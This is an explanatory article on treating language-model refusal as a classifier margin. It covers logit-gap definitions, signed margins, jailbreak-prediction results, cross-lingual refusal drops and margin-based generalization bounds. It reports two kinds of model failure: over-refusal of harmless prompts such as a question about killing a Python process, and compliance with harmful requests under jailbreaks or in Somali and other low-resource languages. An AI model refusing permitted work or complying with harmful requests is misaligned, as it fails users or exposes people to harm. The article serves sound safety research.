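# Safety alignment as a decision margin: can the gap between refusing and complying be measured and widened?

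## What is a decision margin, and how could a refusal have one?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for every possible next piece of text. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. Researchers call this part of the training safety alignment. A model trained this way behaves in one respect like a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, because it sorts requests into those it refuses and those it answers. The margin is learning theory's standard measure of how firmly a classifier decides, and is roughly the distance between an input and the place where the decision would change. Whether a refusal has such a margin, and whether training can widen it, depends first on how a model produces a refusal.

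### From scores to words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits $u$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". The softmax function converts logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. The software can also divide every logit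 by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, but the order of the four words stays the same.

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, whatever the other tokens' logits are. "All" leads "the" by 0.3, so it is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as probable. This lets any pair of tokens serve as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence ... is:", where the verdict is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable.

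Supervised fine-tuning further trains a text-predicting network on example requests, each paired with the response the developers want. Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one marked as better, and adjusts the network towards producing the better one rather than the other. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of preference data, the request is for advice on embezzling money; one response declines and the other starts to explain.

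### Refusal, jailbreak and over-refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Researchers usually have another language model identify refusals using written instructions, and the instructions differ. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through partial and standard refusals, to a shutdown that blocks even related safe requests. A response that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative is at step two, next to full compliance. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) has only two verdicts. It counts a response that gives only a safe alternative as a refusal, and any substantive answer, even a partial one with warnings, as compliance. The two papers can therefore classify the same response differently. A margin requires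 a two-way decision, and for these in-between responses that decision depends partly on the judge.

A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that a model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the final response complies. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that this rate measures only the final outcome, not how the model's scores changed leading up to it.

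Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. Ordinary test questions rarely expose this error. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, on diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. Without any defence, the models refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts. Two existing jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, kept refusals below 1% on average across science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised the XSTest refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points respectively.

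The drawback of those defences appeared on prompts close to the border between harmful and harmless. A margin measures distance from a border, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives this one a working definition using pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in the user's intent. The paper treats refusal as a probability attached to each prompt, and describes how training that raises the probability on harmful prompts can push the region of refusal across the border into harmless ones.

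### Score and distance

The simplest classifier with a margin sorts points $x = (x_1, x_2)$ in a plane into two classes. It computes a score, $w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and puts the point in the plus class if the score is positive and in the minus class if negative. The points that score zero form a straight line called the decision boundary.

Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. The point (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the point (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Both belong to the plus class, the second only just. To find how far each lies from the line, note that $w$ points at right angles to it, so the shortest way to the line runs straight along $w$. Each unit of travel in that direction changes the score by the length of $w$, which here is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. The first point is therefore 20/5 = 4 units from the line and the second 2/5 = 0.4 units:

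$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Doubling $w$ and $b$, to $w = (6, 8)$ and $b = -10$, doesn't move the line, so every point keeps its class. The scores double to 40 and 4, but the length of $w$ also doubles, to 10, so the distances are still 4 and 0.4. The Stanford CS229 machine-learning notes call the score the functional margin and the distance the geometric margin, and point out that rescaling can make the functional margin as large as one likes without changing any decision.

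Both versions multiply the value by +1 if the true class is positive and by −1 if it is negative, so a positive margin means a correct decision and a negative margin means an error. The margin of a whole data set is the smallest margin among its points.

For classifiers that are not linear, Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, define the margin at $x$ as the size of the smallest change to $x$ that reverses the sign of the score. When the boundary is a flat sheet, this definition gives the formula above. Deep networks have no such formula because their scores do not change linearly with the input. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that a margin in the output scores is very different from a margin in the input. The output margin can be computed exactly and quickly, but computing the input margin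 exactly is intractable. They approximate the input margin by dividing the difference in scores by the length of its gradient, which measures how fast the difference changes as the input changes. The gradient takes the place of $w$ in the formula. This approximation treats the network as linear around the input, so it can fail if the boundary is far away.

### The margin of a refusal

Just before a language model begins its answer, it scores the possible first tokens. Some of these typically open a refusal ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") and others a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). The logit gap $g(x)$ is the refusal score minus the compliance score for the prompt $x$, so it is positive when refusal leads. Researchers differ on which tokens to count and how to combine them. Park and colleagues, for instance, average over two word lists and subtract in the opposite order, so in their work a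 positive value means that compliance leads.

With one token on each side, the gap converts directly into odds. A gap of 1 means that the refusing token is 2.7 times as probable as the complying one. A gap of 5 means about 148 to 1, and a gap of 10 about 22,000 to 1. Greedy decoding never picks the complying token at any of these gaps. Under sampling, a gap of 5 would still let it through about 67 times in 10,000 tries, if no other token had a noticeable share. (For averages over word lists the conversion is looser, since an average of logits does not correspond to the total probability of the words on the list.)

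The gap is a score, so its size depends on the scale of the logits. Halving the temperature turns a gap of 5 into a gap of 10. This changes the odds of refusal under sampling, but, as with doubling $w$ and $b$, refusal still leads on exactly the same prompts, and the same rewording of a prompt would reverse that lead. The scale of the logits can also differ between two models because of how their developers trained them. Park and colleagues therefore don't compare raw values across models, since a given value means something different on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, than on Meta's Llama. They rescale each value against reference prompts for the same model. Comparing models in this way requires a normalised margin, which is the margin divided by some measure of the model's scale.

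The gap also lacks the sign that marks a decision as correct. For a harmful prompt the right decision is to refuse, and for a harmless one it is to comply, so the signed margin is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ -g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Suppose one model has a gap of 8 on a harmful prompt and 5 on a harmless prompt about the same topic, so it refuses both. Its signed margins are 8 and −5, because refusing the harmless prompt is a mistake. A second model has gaps of 3 and −3, so it refuses only the harmful prompt and has a signed margin of 3 on each. Testing only harmful prompts would rank the first model far above the second, even though the first wrongly refuses the harmless prompt.

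If training adds a constant $c$ to the gap on every prompt, each harmful prompt gains $c$ in signed margin and each harmless prompt loses $c$, so the sum of the two margins in a harmful–harmless pair stays the same. Only a change that affects the two prompts differently can raise that sum. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes a practical form of this problem, in which strengthening alignment to increase refusals of toxic prompts also disproportionately increases refusals of prompts that merely look toxic. A model can therefore have wide gaps on harmful prompts whether it distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts well or refuses everything.

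### Five quantities under one name

The term "margin" is used for several different quantities. The logit gap is measured at a single token position. Another margin compares whole answers by subtracting the log-probability of a complete compliant answer from that of a complete refusal, where each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Preference training uses the change in this difference since training began. Research on classifiers uses the distance to the decision boundary, measured either inside the network or in the input.

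| Quantity | What it is | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | Refusal score minus compliance score at one position, normally the first | One run of the model on the prompt |
| Sequence margin | Log-probability of a whole refusal minus that of a whole compliant answer | Two written answers and the model's probabilities for them |
| Reward margin | Change in the sequence margin since the reference model (a frozen earlier copy), times a constant, beta | The same, for both copies |
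| Feature margin | Distance from the prompt's internal representation to the boundary between refusing and complying | Access to the network's internals |
| Input margin | Smallest change to the prompt that flips the decision | A search over altered prompts, with no guarantee of finding the smallest |

A large value of one margin does not imply a large value of another. For example, the reward margin is positive whenever training has moved the model towards the refusal, even if the compliant answer is still more probable.

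The logit gap and the feature margin are the most closely related of these measures. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) analyses image classifiers whose last layer is linear. Each class has its own weight vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the internal representation, plus a constant. The distance from the representation to the boundary between two classes is then the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. This is the formula from the flat sheet, in more dimensions. If a language model's last layer has the same form, and we fix one refusing token and one complying token, the divisor is the same for every prompt, so the logit gap and the last-layer feature margin rank that model's prompts in the same order. Neither measures how many words of the prompt someone would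 have to change to reverse the decision.

Feature margins measured at other points in the network can fail to predict whether a model refuses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* combined three language models with a classifier of harmful prompts and measured how far each prompt's score lay from the classifier's threshold. Harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the threshold, on average, than those that the intervention corrected. Harmless prompts that it newly caused the models to refuse also lay closer than those they continued to answer. Both results are what we would expect of a margin. But the models also answered some harmful prompts that were on the correct side of the threshold, meaning the classifier had labelled them as harmful. These made up 67.8% of the remaining failures for Qwen, 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma,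 Google's open model family.

### Two promises

Learning theorists value wide margins for two reasons, and Guo and Zhang review the evidence for both in deep networks. One reason is that, under suitable conditions, the margin gives a provable limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training examples. For refusal, the question is whether a model with wide signed margins on the prompts its developers tried will also decide correctly on other prompts.

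A wide margin should also make a decision resistant to small changes. For the input margin, this is true by definition: if the boundary lies at a distance of 4 from a point, no change smaller than 4 can flip the decision. But a prompt is a string of tokens, so applying this measure requires first deciding what counts as a small change. It could be a swapped word, an added sentence, or a shift in the numbers that represent the words inside the network. The logit gap can be read from a single run of the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a refusal will withstand changes up to a given size. Experiments are needed to test whether a refusal with a wide gap takes a larger change to overturn than one with a narrow gap.

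## How is the gap between refusing and complying measured?

Most work so far uses one of two definitions of the logit gap. They differ in which words count, how to combine the scores, and where to read them. For the same prompt, refusal can be ahead under one definition and compliance under the other.

### Two definitions

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, read the scores once, at the position where the answer begins. They take the highest logit on a list of refusing words, $R$, and subtract the highest logit on a list of complying words, $C$:

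$$g(x) = \max_{i \in R} u_i - \max_{j \in C} u_j$$

The lists come from the first tokens of models' replies to harmful, harmless and neutral prompts. The compliance list has eight entries, including "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here". The refusal list has 24, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "illegal", "However" and the phrase "As an AI". Only the top score on each list counts, so adding a word changes the gap only if that word outscores the rest of its list. Even when the gap is positive, greedy decoding may open the answer with a word on neither list.

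Park and colleagues use averages, and they take a reading at every position of the answer. Their lists hold 26 refusing and 21 complying phrases. At position $t$ they average the ten highest logits from each list, $R_{10}$ and $C_{10}$, and subtract refusal from compliance:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in C_{10}} u_j(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in R_{10}} u_i(t)$$

$S_0$, the value before the answer begins, is the closest counterpart to Li and Liu's gap, with the sign reversed. Averaging reduces the effect of sudden jumps in a single token's score. However, the average also includes words that seldom open an answer, such as "policy" and "guidelines", and fragments of longer phrases, such as the digit 1, which is on the compliance list because of "Step 1".

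A table of made-up first-position logits shows how the definitions can give different results. For simplicity, each list has three words, and the average covers all three.

| Refusing word | Logit | Complying word | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 12 | Sure | 10 |
| Unfortunately | 4 | Here | 9 |
| Cannot | 2 | Certainly | 8 |
| **Highest** | **12** | **Highest** | **10** |
| **Average** | **6** | **Average** | **9** |

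Li and Liu's definition gives a gap of 12 − 10 = 2 in favour of refusal, while the averaging definition gives 9 − 6 = 3 in favour of compliance. The average is misleading here, because greedy decoding would write "Sorry". Several complying words score high but only one refusing word does, and the other two refusing words lower the refusal average.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* combines the scores in a third way. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits:

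$$g_{\text{LSE}}(x) = \ln \sum_{i \in R} e^{u_i} - \ln \sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j}$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusing words' total probability to the complying words', so it converts exactly into odds. In the table it comes to 12.0 − 10.4 = 1.6, which makes a refusing first word about 4.9 times as likely as a complying one. If all three complying words scored 11.5 instead, greedy decoding would still produce "Sorry", and Li and Liu's gap would still be positive at 0.5, but sampling would pick a complying word 1.8 times as often as a refusing one. The highest-score gap therefore suits greedy decoding, and the log-sum-exp gap suits sampling.

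*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) also measures the gap, but without a list of complying tokens. It compares the total probability of the refusing tokens, $P_R$, with that of every other token in the vocabulary, as $\ln(P_R / (1 - P_R))$. This value is zero when the refusing tokens hold exactly half of the probability and positive when they hold more. The paper chose the refusing tokens separately for each model family. For Gemma 2B, a single token was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions.

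All of these measures need the logits of particular words, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold. Some return only the probabilities of the few highest-ranked tokens. Park and colleagues simulated a top-20 limit on a Llama model and found that only 2 to 3% of their refusing tokens were in the top 20. The sign of the truncated measure matched the sign of the full one at 52 to 58% of positions, little better than chance. For now, reliable measurement is mostly limited to models whose weights anyone can download.

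### Before and after safety training

Li and Liu computed the gap for three small models on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public test set. They tested both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the aligned version, which the developers trained further as an assistant.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
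| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 |

The gap widened on 97.5 to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model, so a few extreme prompts cannot account for the shift in the medians. Expressed as odds, the median gap for Llama went from about 2 to 1 in favour of the top refusing word to over 300,000 to 1. The median for Qwen went from about 45 to 1 in favour of complying to 4.5 to 1 in favour of refusing.

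Two of the base models already had positive medians, despite having no safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* found a similar tendency in the written answers of other base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% and 3%. So at least some of the widening strengthens a tendency that base models already have.

It is harder to tell how much of the widening comes from safety training. Li and Liu gave the base models prompts in a chat format that their training had not covered. Unfamiliar markup may make a network produce odd scores for the next token, so some of the widening could come from learning the format. The developers also taught the aligned versions things other than safety, including how to be helpful. The models are also tiny by current standards, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

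Reading only the first token position looks reasonable for catching refusals, because 92.1 to 98.8% of the models' refusals began with a token on the refusal list. These figures don't establish that an answer beginning with a listed token is a refusal, since "However" and "No" can begin many kinds of answer.

The most important thing missing from the comparison is a matching measurement on harmless prompts, which could show whether training simply raised the gap everywhere. Li and Liu ran a narrower control. They plotted the logit of refusing tokens on toxic and neutral prompts for two larger aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it was generally higher on the toxic ones. So something in the prompt raises this logit in these models.

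But the control includes neither base models nor the compliance score. The compliance score is needed because logits tend to rise and fall together, and a rise shared by every token does not change the probabilities. In Park and colleagues' data, the averages of the two word lists had a correlation of 0.979. A proper test would compare the gap, or the sequence margin of whole answers, on harmless prompts before and after training.

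### Following the gap through an answer

Park and colleagues asked whether their measure predicts if a jailbreak will work. They ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on 60 harmful prompts under each of three kinds of jailbreak. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified 285 of the 720 answers (39.6%) as successful jailbreaks.

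They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to the outcome gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every successful jailbreak above every failed one gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them doesn't change it.

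| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| $S_0$, before the answer begins | 0.680 |
| Average of $S_t$ over the first three tokens | 0.723 |
| Average over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| Average over the whole answer | 0.758 |
| How late refusal first takes the lead | 0.784 |
| Refusal-keyword baseline | 0.748 |

The 285 successes and 435 failures form about 124,000 success-failure pairs, and the five-token average puts roughly 96,000 of them in the right order. That is better than chance, but the simple keyword baseline does nearly as well, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.737 to 0.804 for the five-token average, 0.715 to 0.780 for the baseline). The logits have the practical advantage of needing only five tokens. The gap at the first position alone, $S_0$, shown at the top of the table, was the weakest predictor. None of these measures captures harmful reachability, because each run follows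 only one of the answers the model could have given.

Park and colleagues had both a refusal score and a compliance score for 11 combinations of model and jailbreak. On these, the difference between the two scores, averaged over the answer, reached an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal score alone and 0.518, close to chance, for the compliance score alone. This is another reason to be cautious about Li and Liu's control, which uses only the refusal score.

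The pooled AUC of 0.771 also somewhat overstates the method's performance. Many of its pairs compare answers from different models or different kinds of jailbreak, and some kinds work more often than others. Within the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak, the five-token AUC averages 0.717. By model, it is 0.883 for Llama, 0.683 for Gemma, 0.634 for Mistral and 0.574 for Qwen. Even the Llama figure is uncertain, because two of the three jailbreaks succeeded against that model only five and three times.

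The fixed word list fails on Qwen. A classifier that Park and colleagues trained on Qwen's internal activations over the same five tokens reached 0.730, so the network contained information about the outcome that the listed words mostly missed. They also compared $S_t$ with the strength of an internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Compliance scores should fall as that signal rises, but on Qwen they rose with it for two of the three jailbreaks. Park and colleagues treat this as a limit of using one English list for every model, and suggest fitting a list to each model.

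The result also depends on which judge supplies the labels. The five-token AUC was 0.752 with labels from a different classifier, built for the HarmBench test set, and 0.820 with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Comparing one model with another

Raw values of $S_0$ can rank models in the wrong order. Under one of the three jailbreaks, the average on harmful prompts was 7.86 for Qwen, 4.43 for Llama and 3.04 for Mistral, so Mistral appeared least likely to comply. But that jailbreak succeeded on 80% of prompts against Mistral, 58% against Qwen and 55% against Llama. Zero doesn't reliably separate refusal from compliance either. Under another jailbreak, Llama's average was +1.45, which nominally indicates compliance, but 95% of the attempts failed.

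The rescaling that Park and colleagues apply turns each average into a relative position. For every combination of model and jailbreak they also ran 60 harmless requests in the same format, and then computed

$$RP = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where the three terms are the averages of $S$ over successful jailbreaks, over all harmful prompts, and over the harmless requests. A value of 0 means that successful jailbreaks look like the average harmful prompt, and 1 means that they look like harmless requests. For Llama in the first of the examples above, the harmful average was 4.43 and the harmless average 6.50. Successful jailbreaks averaged about 5.15, so the relative position is 0.72/2.07, or 0.35. Multiplying all of the model's logits by a constant, or adding one to every $S$, would leave that number unchanged.

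This solves the problem of scale, but the formula works on group averages, so it cannot give a normalised margin for a single prompt. It also becomes unstable when the harmful and harmless averages are very close, as they were for Mistral under the same jailbreak (0.06 apart). Because the harmful average includes successful jailbreaks, the numerator shrinks as more of them succeed. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is a fifth of the difference between the averages for successes and failures.

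Li and Liu give no such conversion and advise reading the gap within one model. Their own results show why. In the comparison of base and aligned models, Qwen has by far the smallest aligned gap. In another part of the paper they subtract a different set of complying tokens from the logit of "I'm sorry", and there Qwen has the largest gaps while Llama's are only 2 to 4. (That comparison also includes much larger models, so the words may not be the whole reason.)

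### What moves the number

The sensitivity to wording is considerable even within a model. Li and Liu recomputed the gap on 100 AdvBench prompts with other lists:

| Word list | Qwen-0.5B | Llama-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| With synonyms added | 4.4 (99%) | 12.7 (100%) | 14.3 (100%) |
| Three words on each side | 1.8 (85%) | −0.3 (52%) | 0.9 (79%) |
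| Leading spaces standardised | 0.9 (86%) | 5.2 (96%) | 2.1 (91%) |

Each cell gives the mean gap and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which refusal leads. The last row concerns leading spaces. Vocabularies often hold separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and the two can have very different scores. Adding synonyms made no difference because the top-scoring words were already on the lists. The three-word lists removed all of Llama's apparent margin. They changed the ranking of prompts less. The rank correlation with the original gap, which is 1 when both measures rank the prompts identically, was 0.82 for Llama, 0.85 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma.

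Park and colleagues saw the same pattern on 60 Llama answers. Adding refusing words moved the average $S_0$ from +1.55 to −0.43, and adding complying words moved it to +4.00, while the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. Few jailbreaks succeeded in this subset, so the AUC is imprecise. The order of prompts within a model evidently changes much less than the size or sign of the gap, so claims about which prompts are safer are better supported than claims about how safe a model is.

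"I" is a particularly ambiguous first word because both "I can't" and "I can help" begin with it. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) found that an answer opening with "I" is usually a refusal, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* includes the word on its refusal list for every model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by scoring all three tokens of the opening "I can't". On Llama-3.2-3B, that opening accounted for about 88% of refusals, and its log-probability separated refusals from other answers with an AUC of 0.764. This method misses refusals that start some other way.

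Neither an English list nor a gap measured only on English prompts is reliable for prompts in other languages. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7% in Somali. Refusals fell from 100% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B and from 96% to 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found a similar drop across 23 languages, from 87.9% refusals in languages with plentiful training text to 43.9% in those with little. Harmfulness could still be detected inside the models, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the languages.

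Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how far harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili shift a model's internal state in the direction that marks harmful prompts in English. For nearly every pairing of model and language, the shift was under 10% of the English one. Both findings can be true if a model represents harm in these languages in a form that doesn't trigger its English refusal mechanism. Either way, a wide gap on English prompts is poor evidence of a wide gap on the same requests in Somali or Twi.

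A prompt's format can shift the measured gap even when the request is harmless. On Gemma, Park and colleagues' harmless requests had an average $S_0$ of 6.69 to 9.74, depending on which jailbreak's format surrounded them. In one single-turn format, the average over the whole answer was negative for three of the four models, meaning that refusing words outscored complying words in answers to harmless requests. Park and colleagues attribute such negative values mainly to format and do not interpret them as refusals. Li and Liu say that compressing a model's weights to save memory can also change the gap substantially, though they had not studied this systematically.

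*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tests how temperature affects refusals. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of several temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose five labels did not all agree rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time, so Larsen attributes the disagreement there to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

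Larsen judged finished answers and did not measure gaps, but a modest gap could produce such results. If a prompt has a gap of 3, and only one refusing word and one complying word have any real chance of coming first, the complying word has a probability of 4.7% at temperature 1. The chance that it opens at least one of five answers is then about 22%. At temperature 0.3, the effective gap is 10, and that chance falls to about 1 in 4,400.

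## Does a wide gap promise correct behaviour on new prompts?

Developers can measure signed margins on the prompts they used in safety training, but users will send prompts whose margins nobody has measured. The margin bound, a theorem from learning theory, gives an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong on new examples, based on how wide its margins are on the training examples.

### The margin bound

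Suppose a training set has $n$ examples, each independent of the others and from the same random source as the new examples. Pick a threshold $\gamma$ above zero. Then, except with a small probability $\delta$ that the training set is unrepresentative,

$$P\big(m(x) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \frac{\#\{i : m(x_i) \le \gamma\}}{n} \;+\; \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak{R}_n(F) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

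The error rate on new examples is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus $2/\gamma$ times the Rademacher complexity of the model class, plus a term that accounts for chance in which training examples were drawn.

The share of training examples with small margins includes mistakes as well as correct decisions with margins below $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ increases this share but shrinks the complexity term, so the bound is most useful when nearly all the training examples have wide margins.

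The model class $F$ is the set of all scoring functions that training could have produced. Its Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise. Suppose a coin toss labels each training example +1 or −1. For each function in the class, the average of score times label over the examples measures how well its scores agree with the labels. The complexity is the expected value of the largest such average over all coin tosses. The labels have no pattern, so any agreement comes from the flexibility of the class. A class that fits noise well could also fit a real training set without learning anything that holds for new examples.

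The sampling term covers ordinary bad luck. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence it is 0.012.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a bound of this form with a constant of 8 instead of 2. One extra factor of 2 came from an inequality in the proof, and later authors removed it, according to *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018). Another is needed because their bound allows $\gamma$ to be chosen after looking at the data, which the version above doesn't.

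Older bounds depended on how many ways a class of models could label a data set, a number that can be so large for neural networks that the bounds are useless. Margins help because a class that can produce almost any labelling may produce only a few with a large margin. Koltchinskii and Panchenko also constructed a case in which the bound would fail if $1/\gamma$ were replaced by anything that grows more slowly as $\gamma$ shrinks, so the dependence on the margin cannot be improved in general.

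### Widening the margin and rescaling it

For linear classifiers, the complexity is at most $\Lambda R/\sqrt{n}$ if the weight vector $w$ has length at most $\Lambda$ and every data point lies within a distance $R$ of the origin. With coin-toss labels, the best $w$ points along the sum of the data points, each multiplied by its label. That sum is a random walk of $n$ steps, each no longer than $R$, so its typical length is at most $R\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying by $\Lambda$ and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

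Take $\Lambda R = 10$, $n$ = 10,000 and $\gamma = 1$. The complexity is 10/100 = 0.1, and the complexity term is twice that, 0.2. If 3% of the training examples have margins of 1 or less, the error rate on new examples is at most 0.03 + 0.2 + 0.012, or about 24%. (Bringing the complexity term down to 0.01 would take four million examples.)

Training might double the margins by finding a boundary twice as far from the data without increasing the norm of the weights. Doubling all the weights would also double the margins, but it would leave the boundary in place.

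| | Norm bound × data radius | $\gamma$ | Complexity term | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 24.2% |
| Wider margins, same norm bound | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 14.2% |
| Original weights doubled | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 24.2% |

Doubling the weights does not tighten the bound, because the margin and the norm grow by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore calls normalisation critical to a valid bound. Without it, scaling up any classifier that fits its training data would push the complexity term towards zero, even if the classifier did badly on new data.

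The same argument applies to the logit gap, because lowering the temperature widens it without changing any greedy decision. Larger logits could therefore account for part of the widening that Li and Liu measured between base and aligned models. A raw logit gap carries no guarantee about new prompts, because the bound requires dividing the gap by a quantity that reflects the complexity of the model class. Park and colleagues' relative position removes the effect of scale, but no theorem connects it to an error rate.

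A developer who only wants to know the error rate can estimate it more easily by testing the model on fresh prompts. If the model makes mistakes on 3% of 10,000 prompts not used in training, its error rate on prompts from the same source is, with 95% confidence, at most 4.2%. This limit is much tighter than the 24% above because the calculation adds only the sampling term, and it doesn't require margins. Margin bounds are more interesting as a possible explanation of why some training carries over to new examples and some doesn't.

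For linear classifiers the theory is now essentially complete. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a margin bound that matches the known lower limit up to a constant factor. When every training example has a margin above $\gamma$, their complexity term is proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2 n)}{\gamma^2 n}$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin for weights of length 1 and data of radius 1. The worked example has a margin of 0.1 on this scale, so the expression comes to 0.056, and doubling the margin reduces it to 0.017. Widening the margin thus cuts the term to less than a third, where the older formula only halves it. The theorem leaves the constant in front unspecified, so neither number is an error rate.

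### Neural networks

A neural network has many weight matrices, one after another, and a bound has to measure their combined scale. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a limit on how much the whole network can stretch a difference between two inputs, provided the steps between the matrices do no stretching of their own. (This limit is also an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.) Their measure of complexity, $R_A$, is this product times a correction that depends on the other details of the weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the complexity term is

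$$\frac{\lVert X \rVert_2 \, R_A}{\gamma \, n}$$

where $\lVert X \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length $R$, this equals $R \cdot R_A/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, which has the same shape as the linear formula with $R_A$ in place of the norm bound. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the logits and the product of norms, so rescaling is again useless.

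A network can have wide raw margins on all its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, first with their correct labels and then with random ones. With random labels, the network can memorise the answers but can't learn anything that would help with new pictures. The raw margins at the end of training looked similar in the two cases. When the margins were divided by $R_A\lVert X \rVert_2/n$, those for random labels were clearly smaller.

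The normalised margins were also wider on easier real tasks. They were far wider on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and much narrower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes instead of ten. During training, the product of the norms kept growing long after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised.

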